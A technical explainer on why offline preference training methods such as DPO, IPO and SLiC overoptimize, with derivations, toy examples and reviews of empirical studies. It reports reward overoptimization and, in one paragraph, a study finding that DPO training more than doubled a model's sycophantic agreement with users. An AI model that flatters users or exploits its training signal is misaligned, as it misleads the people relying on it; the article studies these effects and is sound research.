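# Why Offline Preference Training Overoptimizes Without an Explicit Reward Model

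## What is a direct preference objective, and what does it mean to overoptimize one?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Unlike those steps, preference training uses judgements about which of two passable answers people would rather have. Human raters (or, increasingly, another model) pick between two responses to the same prompt, and the training shifts the model toward the kind of response they picked.

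In the older way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Since 2023, simpler methods have dropped the reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known are direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Each of these methods, also called direct alignment algorithms, minimizes what we call a direct preference objective. Open training recipes still use them. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses DPO for its preference-tuning stage.

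Overoptimization is a long-known problem in RLHF. When a model is trained too long against the reward model, its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Direct preference objectives have the same problem, even though they train without an explicit reward model. The way these objectives are derived shows why this is odd.

### Comparisons, rewards and the KL penalty

A comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To learn from many comparisons one needs some assumption about how raters choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952. It credits every response with a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets

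p(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds; a lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. Much depends on this below.

Fitting a reward model is then ordinary classification. Developers adjust r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

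−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The second step of RLHF trains the policy, that is, the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. It maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference, and β sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

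The KL divergence in that penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 while the policy has moved to 0.5 and 0.5. The reverse KL is then 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL is more sensitive to the policy producing responses that the reference almost never produced, while forward KL is more sensitive to the policy no longer producing responses that were common under the reference.

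### Taking the reward model out

DPO rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the proof, which needs only a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Dividing the objective by β and gathering everything under one sum gives

Σ_y π(y) log [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ].

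The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution over responses. It only fails to sum to one. Call its sum Z, divide by it, and call the result π_r:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π_r, the objective becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, which is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting more extreme.

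As a recipe this is useless, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are some 10^235 strings of fifty tokens. But one can run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The intractable Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and Z cancels:

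r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [ log(π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ].

The bracket is the margin, which we write m. It measures how far the policy has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, counting from where the reference policy started. Now put the policy in training in place of π_r and insert the difference into the reward-model loss. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the comparisons:

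−log σ(βm).

Computing the objective takes four log-probabilities per comparison, two from the policy and two from the reference model. It requires no reward model, fresh responses or reinforcement learning.

The DPO objective still contains a reward. Any policy π can be read as the optimal policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), called its implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this form loses no generality, because every reward function differs from some reward of this form only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the two therefore predict the same preferences.

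At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, every margin is zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The margin is then log 4, or 1.39, and the modelled chance of the recorded choice rises from 50% to only 53%. To reach 90%, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion. Spread over fifty tokens, that is a factor of only 1.55 per token. Small values of β therefore allow large shifts in these odds, and such shifts reduce the loss.

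A gradient step on the loss raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with a weight β σ(−βm) that shrinks as the margin m in favor of y_w grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

### One family of losses

The logistic function comes from the Bradley–Terry model, but other choices are possible. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe that fitting a reward to comparisons is binary classification, for which statisticians have long used various convex loss functions. Any of these can be used to build a direct preference objective, whose general form is the average of g(βm) over comparisons, where m is the margin and g is convex and decreasing at zero. DPO uses the logistic loss for g, SLiC uses the hinge loss found in support vector machines, and IPO uses a squared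 loss.

| Objective | Loss on one comparison with margin m | Where the pull on the pair ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βm)) | Nowhere; it only weakens |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | At m = 1/(2β); beyond that it reverses |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | At m = 1/β; beyond that the loss is flat |

The scale of β in the IPO row varies between papers. Azar and colleagues, who devised IPO (and write τ for β), regress the margin to a target of 1/(2β), and we do the same. *BPO* (2024), on preference training with fresh responses, also writes the loss this way. Tang and colleagues use (βm − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β, so their β for IPO is twice ours. An IPO run that they would label β = 0.1 has a target margin of 10 and counts here as β = 0.05. A comparison of DPO with IPO "at the same β" therefore depends partly on which convention is used.

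SLiC has also changed. Its original form, reproduced in *3D-Properties* (2024), applies the hinge to the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, uses no reference policy, and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. A refinement later in 2023, described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), divided each response's probability by its probability under the reference policy, which made SLiC a hinge-loss variant of DPO. The table shows the later form, without the likelihood term.

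### Where the KL penalty went

Unlike RLHF, the losses in the table have no explicit KL term, although DPO was derived from an objective with one. They retain only β and the π_ref inside the margin, and it is unclear whether these still keep the policy near the reference.

Tang and colleagues expand the loss around m = 0, where training begins. The first-order term pushes margins up. The second-order term, proportional to β² times the average of m², penalizes any departure from the reference, so it restrains the policy near the start of training. However, this average is over responses in the dataset. The true reverse KL has the same gradient as a squared penalty on the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. The two sets of responses may be similar early in training but can differ later, and the policy can then stay close to the reference on the dataset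 while moving far from it on other responses. When Tang and colleagues tracked the squared penalty and the KL during training on a summarization task, the two moved together for large β. For small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and the two were only loosely related.

DPO and RLHF are therefore equivalent only at the global minimum of the loss, and only when the comparisons are rich enough to make that minimum unique. Training is not guaranteed to reach such a minimum, and real datasets lack the comparisons needed to make it unique.

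How rich the comparisons are depends on their coverage, which is how well they sample the responses a policy might give. Coverage of a policy π can be measured by summing π(y|x)²/π_data(y|x) over all responses and averaging over prompts, where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Lower values mean better coverage. A policy that puts all its weight on a response that π_data produces once in a thousand draws scores 1,000, and if π_data never produces that response, the score is infinite. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that a theorem may assume. The first is a low score for one good policy against which the trained model is compared. The second is a low score for every policy in the class, including those that favour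 nonsense. Guarantees for plain DPO rely on the second condition, which cannot realistically be met for language.

### Proxy and quality without a reward model

In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for true quality, which is what people would think of the answers. Overoptimization is the stretch of training in which the score rises while true quality falls. This definition is harder to apply to a direct preference objective, which has no separate score to plot.

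The training objective itself, which measures fit to the recorded comparisons, is a better candidate for the proxy than the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Overoptimization then means that further optimizing this fit lowers true quality. The implicit reward is an awkward proxy because its average over the policy's own responses is, by definition, β times the reverse KL, which goes up whenever the model moves away from the reference, whether or not the answers improve. Researchers still commonly plot quality against KL to show how far the optimization has gone. They must estimate the KL by sampling from the model, since the loss does not contain it.

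True quality also has to be measured by a proxy. Most studies use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually another language model, prefers the model's response to some fixed alternative. Training has not been optimizing against this proxy, but a fall in win rate could in principle still reflect a quirk of the judge. It is stronger evidence of a fall in quality when different judges agree.

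### Quality rises, then falls

The standard evidence comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts using about 92,000 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. After SFT, they trained each model for one epoch (a single pass over the data) with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

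Under all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Runs with small β, which limits KL only loosely, did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept climbing. At a batch size of 128, that point comes after about 180 updates, just past the 150 updates of learning-rate warmup. Training for one epoch uses each comparison at most once, so it is hard to attribute the decline to memorizing examples through repetition.

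The 1B models degraded almost at once, while the larger ones held out longer. IPO reached lower KL than the other two objectives and showed little or no decline at 6.9B. This team scales IPO to a target margin of 1/β, the same margin at which SLiC's loss goes flat, so a smaller target cannot explain IPO's advantage over SLiC. More likely, IPO does better because it pulls back pairs that overshoot the target.

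For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking the training comparisons had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared within any one model size. The choice of KL does not explain why win rates rise and then fall. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted win rates against the average of log(π/π_ref) over the chosen responses, which is roughly the negative of the forward KL if SFT has trained the reference policy on those responses.

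With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so no individual dip is conclusive. The pattern across 63 combinations of loss, β and model size is stronger evidence, though the task is narrow and there is only one judge model. A smaller check with Gemma2-2b on a dialogue dataset showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC.

A few months earlier, Tang and colleagues had also studied summarization, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge and training for 20,000 steps. Performance again rose with KL and then fell, peaking at a similar height and a similar KL whichever loss they used. For DPO, β = 0.01 let the policy move far from its starting point and lose quality, β = 100 kept it too close to gain much, and values around 1 did best. Two independent teams with different models and judges thus found the same curve, although they disagree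 somewhat on whether the choice of loss matters.

In more recent work, the decline comes later in training but still occurs. Barla and colleagues ran DPO on Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B with UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, and measured each model's win rate against the same model before DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Every model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped markedly. Stopping where the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not pick the best checkpoint. Barla and colleagues were promoting their own remedy, so they had some interest in the DPO baseline failing, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, though the paper is newer. Still, they tested larger models on a much broader task than summarizing Reddit posts.

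*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubles during the DPO stage and stays up through the reinforcement learning that follows. This is an undesirable effect of preference training in a current recipe, but it does not yet show overoptimization in the sense used here, because the finding compares whole stages of training rather than a peak with what comes after it, and because the size of the effect depended on which preference comparisons went into the DPO stage.

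### The puzzle

Overoptimization in RLHF is usually attributed to errors in the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them. Some of these responses are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and some of those get scores that are too high. Training reinforces the overrated responses, and quality falls. This explanation requires both a reward model to exploit and new responses generated during training.

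Direct preference training fits a classifier to a fixed set of comparisons, without an explicit reward model. Performance can start to decline before the first pass through the data is over. Rafailov and colleagues asked at the end of the DPO paper how overoptimization would appear in their method. A year later, a partly overlapping team plotted the decline and called the result "puzzling".

The exploitable reward may have moved from an explicit model into the policy. Like an explicit reward, an implicit one assigns a value to every response, including the great majority that appear in no comparison. An RLHF policy has to generate an overrated response to discover it. A policy trained with DPO does not, because its implicit reward is computed from its own probabilities, so overrating a response means making it too probable. This explanation requires that the values of unseen responses can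 go wrong while the loss on the comparisons stays low. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the loss leaves those values largely undetermined.

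## Why does the training loss leave unseen responses undetermined?

A direct preference objective depends on the policy only through its margins, and each margin involves just two responses from the data. Policies that agree on every margin therefore have the same loss, however much they differ on other responses. Rafailov and colleagues, who measured the rise and fall of win rates with Pythia models, argue that this is why quality can drop while the loss keeps improving. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) originally made the argument for simulated robots. In that setting, a rater compares two short stretches of movement, and DPO is the special case in which each stretch is a single action and both start from the same state.

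### What a comparison pins down

List all possible responses to all prompts, and next to each write its log-ratio, d(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). These numbers form one enormously long vector d, which records everything that training has done to the policy. A comparison becomes a vector q of the same length, with +1 in the place of the chosen response, −1 in the place of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying q and d entry by entry and adding up gives the margin, q · d, so the loss is

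Σ_i g(β q_i · d),

where g is the logistic, squared or hinge loss. Stack the vectors q_i as the rows of a matrix Q, and the loss depends on d only through the product Qd.

With four possible responses to one prompt and two comparisons, in which y_1 beats y_2 and y_3 beats y_2, the rows of Q are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0). Adding (0, 0, 0, 1) to d changes neither margin, because no comparison involves y_4. Adding (1, 1, 1, 0) also leaves both margins unchanged, because it raises the entries for the three compared responses equally. The vectors u for which Qu = 0 make up the null space of Q, and a policy can move along any of them without changing the loss.

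With real data, Q has a very large null space. Q has a row for each comparison and a column for each response, and n rows can fix at most n numbers. The TL;DR data have about 92,000 comparisons, a tiny fraction of the number of possible responses to even one prompt. For any one prompt, the comparisons can fix the ratios between the probabilities of the responses they link, but they don't determine the total probability of those responses or how the policy divides the remaining probability among all the others.

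As Hejna and colleagues point out, requiring probabilities to sum to one removes a familiar ambiguity, the constant that can be added to every reward. A policy cannot multiply all its probabilities by the same factor, because they would no longer sum to one. But this requirement removes the ambiguity only if the comparisons cover every response. If even one response is outside the data, its probability can rise or fall to offset any change in the total probability of the others.

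### The proposition and its first condition

Rafailov and colleagues state this as a proposition. The loss has infinitely many minima that place weight on unseen responses if some non-zero vector in the null space involves only responses in the dataset and every prompt has at least one response that is not in the dataset.

The proof is a construction. Start from a policy that minimizes the loss, take the null-space vector u that the first condition supplies, with at least one negative entry, and add it to the log-probabilities. No margin changes, so the loss stays at its minimum, but the probabilities may no longer sum to one. Hand the missing probability to the unseen response. No comparison involves that response, so again no margin changes, and the result is a proper policy with the same loss as before. Different multiples of u give different policies, hence the infinite number. (If u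 also has positive entries, the total can come out above one, with nothing left to hand over. Using a small enough multiple of u avoids this, provided the original policy gave the unseen response some probability.)

The second condition is trivial for language, since no dataset contains every response to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call the first condition harder and offer conflicting preferences as a way to meet it, but any dataset with at least one comparison appears to meet it. Let u be −1 for every compared response to some prompt and 0 everywhere else. Each comparison for that prompt has one +1 and one −1, so the two contributions cancel and u lies in the null space. Since u is nonzero only for responses in the dataset, it satisfies the first condition whether or not the raters ever disagreed.

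Conflicting preferences do give the DPO loss a minimum from which the proof can start. If y_1 beats y_2 every time, the loss log(1 + exp(−βm)) keeps falling toward zero as the margin m grows, but no policy with finite log-ratios reaches zero. If c_1 raters prefer y_1 and c_2 prefer y_2, there is a finite minimum at βm = log(c_1/c_2), as Hejna and colleagues show for their own version of the loss. There is also a finite minimum if the preferences form a loop, where y_1 beats y_2, y_2 beats y_3, and y_3 beats y_1. DPO has a finite minimum only if every comparison belongs to such a loop, counting two opposite verdicts on one pair as the shortest loop.

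The IPO and SLiC losses reach a minimum at finite margins, so the proposition applies to them on any dataset. It applies to DPO only when there is a good deal of disagreement among the dataset's preference labels.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible responses and two comparisons, one preferring y_1 to y_2 and the other preferring y_2 to y_1. Neither comparison includes y_3. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among the policies that minimize the DPO loss. The margin between y_1 and y_2 is undefined for the second policy, because both log-ratios are minus infinity, but the policy makes sense as the limit of (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) as ε shrinks to zero. If the reference policy gives y_1 and y_2 equal probability, the margin is exactly zero for every positive ε, however small, and the loss stays at its minimum of log 2 per comparison. Hejna and colleagues avoid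 the undefined margin by using (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) in an otherwise identical example.

The reference policy is also a minimizer here. Training starts there, and the gradients from the two comparisons cancel, so training on the full dataset would never move the policy. The loss does not push the policy toward (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), but if something else moved it there, the loss would not move it back.

### Zero loss, near the reference and far from it

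An example with IPO shows more clearly what happens to the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy, and the data contain one comparison between two of them. Set β = 0.5, so the target margin 1/(2β) is 1. The loss is then zero whenever the chosen response is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the rejected one. This holds for every policy that gives the chosen, rejected and uncompared responses probabilities (0.731s, 0.269s, 1 − s), where s, the total probability of the compared pair, can be anything between 0 and 1. The table gives three of these policies, with the KL in nats.

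| Probabilities of chosen, rejected and unseen response | IPO loss | KL from the reference | Implicit reward of the unseen response minus that of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.487, 0.179, 0.333 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| 0.073, 0.027, 0.900 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| 0.0007, 0.0003, 0.999 | 0 | 1.09 | 3.61 |

Given a reward for all three responses, the RLHF objective would differ between these policies because it subtracts β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The IPO loss is the same for each of them, because it has no KL term and uses π_ref only at the two responses in the comparison.

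In one sense the KL penalty still applies, because each policy in the table exactly maximizes reward minus β times KL when the reward is the policy's own implicit reward. In the first row, the unseen response's implicit reward falls between those of the other two responses. In the second row, it is well above the chosen response's, and this extra reward, which no evidence supports, offsets the extra divergence. RLHF weighs the KL against a reward that stays fixed while the policy trains. In a direct preference objective, the reward is a function of the policy, so however far the policy moves from the reference, it is still optimal under its own implicit reward.

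Raising β does not make the loss determine the probabilities of unseen responses. At β = 5 the target margin shrinks to 0.1, and the policy (0.0525, 0.0475, 0.900) meets it exactly with a KL of 0.70, almost as large as before. Yet in practice larger values of β do keep the policy closer to the reference, as they did in the summarization experiments. Since minima of the loss can be at any distance from the reference, the explanation must be how training reaches one. Training starts at the reference, where every log-ratio is zero, so it can reach a small target margin without moving the policy far.

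Hejna and colleagues instead multiply the log-probability of the rejected item by a factor λ between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, without a reference policy, the loss becomes −log σ(log π(y_w) − λ log π(y_l)). Lowering both probabilities by the same factor now raises the loss. With λ = 0.5, the first policy in the table has a loss of 0.63 and the second 1.18, whereas with λ = 1 their losses would be equal. This regularizer performed best of those the team tried on its robot tasks.

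In all these examples the unseen response is bad, which is misleading for language. If a model gives each token of a fifty-token summary a probability of 0.5, the whole summary has a probability of about 10^−15. The reference policy therefore already places practically all its weight on responses that appear in no comparison. So does any good policy, because a good answer is hardly ever a word-for-word copy of one in the dataset. Weight on unseen responses, which is all that the proposition guarantees, does no harm by itself, but the loss is the same whether that weight goes to sensible paraphrases of the chosen response or to nonsense.

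### When raters never disagree

Many preference datasets contain only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so few of them can conflict. The proposition does not cover this case for DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes it by assuming that no response belongs to more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every margin can then grow without affecting the others, and the loss approaches its lower limit of zero only as all the margins go to infinity.

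They prove that, at that limit, a policy is a global minimizer of the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response a probability above zero. The chosen responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so a minimizer can put nearly all its probability on responses that never occur in the training data.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses in a pair the same probability. One policy gives the chosen response a probability close to 1 and the rejected response 10^−10. Another gives the chosen response 10^−10 and the rejected response 10^−20, and puts the remaining probability on an unseen string, so it almost never produces the response that raters preferred. Under both policies, the chosen response is ten billion times as probable as the rejected one, so the margin is 23 and the loss is 0.095.

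The theorem holds for every positive β. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but "cannot alter the final destination". They describe the result as an odd kind of overfitting. An overfitted model usually reproduces its training examples too closely, but this one could fit the comparisons perfectly while almost never producing anything like the good responses in them. To address this, they first fit a separate reward model and then train the policy to match its scores.

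Fisch and colleagues remark in a footnote that the same conclusions follow from the proposition of Rafailov and colleagues under slightly different assumptions. Strictly speaking, the two results are complementary, because the proposition starts from a minimum of the DPO loss, while the theorem concerns data for which no model with finite log-ratios can reach one. This difference matters for overoptimization. If the data contain enough conflicting preferences, DPO training can converge at finite margins. Otherwise, the gradient never reaches zero and the margins keep growing for as long as training continues, while the loss still doesn't determine the total probability of the compared responses.

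### A tree with 27 responses

Nobody can list all of a language model's possible responses to see where the probability has gone. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used a toy problem, called a Tree MDP, that is small enough to list every response. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step choice.) From a single starting point, the policy makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, which gives 27 possible sequences. This is similar to a language model with a three-token vocabulary writing three-token texts.

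The policy was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. The team first trained it to imitate three demonstrated sequences, as a small-scale version of SFT, and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of the three. They tried β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and tracked the sequences' probabilities throughout training.

All three objectives moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, where it tended to concentrate on a few. Under IPO and SLiC, the compared sequences could lose most of their probability. Under DPO, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability in some runs but not in others, and three further repetitions at β = 0.1 varied just as much. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this variation as a symptom of the problem, since different runs can reach different solutions when the loss has many. Ordinary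 training instability could also contribute, because the network was so small and there was only one comparison.

The IPO and SLiC runs are more informative because, on a single comparison, both objectives have minima at finite margins, and many of those minima are harmless, like the one in the first row of the table. The network did not end up at one of these harmless minima. The trend was also similar at all three values of β, as expected if β sets the margins but does not affect the total probability of the pair.

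The experiment uses a single comparison to exaggerate the scarcity of data. Apart from that pair, no sequence in the tree is better or worse than another, so the results show that probability moved to sequences outside the data but not that quality fell.

Rafailov and colleagues also describe the leak token by token. One can read the score a model gives a possible next token as an estimate of the total reward obtainable by choosing it. The value of any point in the text is then a soft maximum over the estimates for the whole vocabulary, including tokens that no response in the data uses at that point. Overestimating such a token raises the value of the tokens that lead up to it. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on recorded behaviour, has long had the same problem. As β shrinks, the soft maximum approaches the true maximum, and a single overrated token can dominate it. This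 would fit the Pythia runs, in which small values of β ended up doing worst. But small values also require larger margins, which is a simpler explanation, and no experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

### Real networks share their parameters

The arguments so far assume that training can set each response's log-ratio independently, but a language model produces every response with the same few billion weights. An update that makes one summary less likely therefore also affects other responses, including its paraphrases and those that contain its opening words. Someone could accept the argument about the null space of Q and still deny that training moves a real network within it.

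Sharing parameters does not make the solution unique. Near any given setting of the weights, holding the margins of all the TL;DR comparisons constant imposes at most one condition per comparison, which leaves billions of directions in which the weights of the largest Pythia model can still change. However, many of those directions may hardly affect what the model writes, and nothing in particular makes gradient descent follow the ones that do.

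The objection is right on that last point. If each response in the three-response IPO example has its own independent score and training starts from the uniform reference, gradient descent ends at about (0.506, 0.186, 0.307), with the unseen response slightly less probable than before. The disastrous minima exist, but gradient descent does not reach them here. The loss allows an undetermined response to end up with a bad probability, but something else has to cause it.

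If every response had an independent score, an update on one pair would leave all other scores unchanged. Shared parameters can carry the update over to responses that nobody compared, and the loss does not measure whether the resulting changes are right. Fisch and colleagues prove that this carryover can happen even in a very simple bag-of-words model, where each token has one score and the probability of a text depends only on which tokens it contains and how often.

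Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "answer", all texts have two words, and the raters preferred "good answer" to "bad answer". The word "answer" occurs in both texts, so training doesn't change its score, but raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. At the start, each of the nine possible texts has a probability of 0.111. When the scores of "good" and "bad" reach +1 and −1, "good answer" has a probability of 0.163 and "good good" has 0.443. At +4 and −4, "good answer" has fallen to 0.018 and "good good" has risen to 0.964. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls throughout, from 0.69 at the start to 0.60 and then 0.37.

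In such a bag-of-words model, an upper bound on the chosen text's probability never rises during DPO training, and it falls at every step unless the chosen and rejected texts differ in at most one token count. The text that gains probability relative to the chosen one repeats the token whose count in the chosen text most exceeds its count in the rejected text. Modern language models are less crude, since a bag of words ignores both the prompt and word order. But the result shows that sharing parameters is not a safeguard in itself, and the recurrent network in the tree experiment also leaked probability even though it shared its parameters.

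The evidence is less direct for full-sized language models. If many policies fitted the comparisons about equally well but differed in their other responses, training loss should be only loosely related to win rate, as it was for DPO and SLiC in the Pythia runs. That loose relation is weak evidence by itself, because the runs used different values of β, which change the scale of the loss. However, the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward does not depend on that scale, and it predicted win rate no better than the loss did.

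The same experiments offer some evidence of how a network scores responses the data don't cover. Rafailov and colleagues had each model write summaries of held-out posts and tested how well a summary's length predicted its log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). Length explained far more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features of the comparisons and extrapolates from them. If the chosen summaries are often somewhat longer, such a model will favour longer summaries in general, including ones unlike any that a rater has judged. Adding a length correction to the 2.8B model's objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent the decline, so length cannot be the only feature responsible.

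## Why do both responses in a pair lose probability, and does it do harm?

In the bag-of-words model, training to prefer "good answer" to "bad answer" made "good answer" less probable than before. Similarly, developers who track both responses while training full-sized language models with DPO often find that both become less probable. The rejected response's probability falls faster, so the margin grows even as the model becomes less likely to write the answer raters preferred. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", because the lost probability must go to other responses.

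### What one update does

The gradient of the DPO loss on one comparison is

−β σ(−βm) [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, so it pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down, and the factor in front sets how hard. In that factor, σ(−βm) is the chance that the implicit reward gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.1 once the policy agrees with the rater at 90% confidence, and 0.9 if the policy disagrees with equal confidence. DPO therefore works hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

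*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that this weight shrinks once the margin is wide enough, even if both responses have become very improbable, so the loss does not push their probabilities back up.

The simplest example is a policy that stores one independent score, or logit, per response. A response's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The gradient ∇ log π(y) with respect to the logits has 1 − π(y) in y's own entry and −π(y′) in the entry for each other response y′. Subtracting the gradient for y_l from the gradient for y_w cancels the probabilities and leaves +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. Training on the pair therefore adds some amount a to the chosen logit, subtracts the same amount from the rejected logit and leaves all other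 logits unchanged.

Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.1, the rejected one 0.6 and an unseen one 0.3, and a has reached 1. Multiplying these probabilities by e, 1/e and 1 respectively gives 0.272, 0.221 and 0.300, which add up to 0.793. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The unseen response has gained eight percentage points although its logit did not change, because the rejected response lost more than the chosen one gained.

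This gain is temporary. At a = 2, the chosen, rejected and unseen responses have probabilities 0.66, 0.07 and 0.27, so the unseen response is already below where it started. It stays above its starting probability only while e^a is less than the initial ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's, which is 6 here.

The chosen response's probability can never fall in this table. Training multiplies its exponential by e^a and every other exponential by at most 1, so its share of the total always grows. The same is true when a prompt has several comparisons that all share the same chosen response. Otherwise, a response can lose probability if another comparison rejects it or if a different chosen response to the same prompt gains faster. So when each prompt has only one comparison, the chosen response can lose probability only if the model shares parameters between responses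 or between prompts.

### The condition for a fall

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) with respect to the shared weights. A small step on this comparison, with learning rate η, changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: ηβσ(−βm) (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l),

rejected: ηβσ(−βm) (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

The change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected response's is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖². This is never negative, so the margin never shrinks, even when both responses lose probability. The chosen response loses probability exactly when g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. If the gradients point in similar directions but the chosen response's is long enough, both responses can gain. In the table of independent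 logits, ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l equals 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is always positive, so the chosen response always gains probability.

Real training uses more elaborate optimizers and many pairs per step, so this is only a guide. But it helps in comparing researchers' explanations, most of which concern either how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability or how similar the two responses are.

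### Rejected responses that are already improbable

*3D-Properties* attributes the loss of probability to the push on the rejected response. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into suppression of rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The paper differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The derivative for the rejected response is larger than the derivative for the chosen one by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). With β below 1, as π(y_l) approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response goes to infinity and the derivative for the chosen one goes to zero. Training then does little but suppress the rejected response, which also lowers the chosen response's probability because the two share many tokens and patterns.

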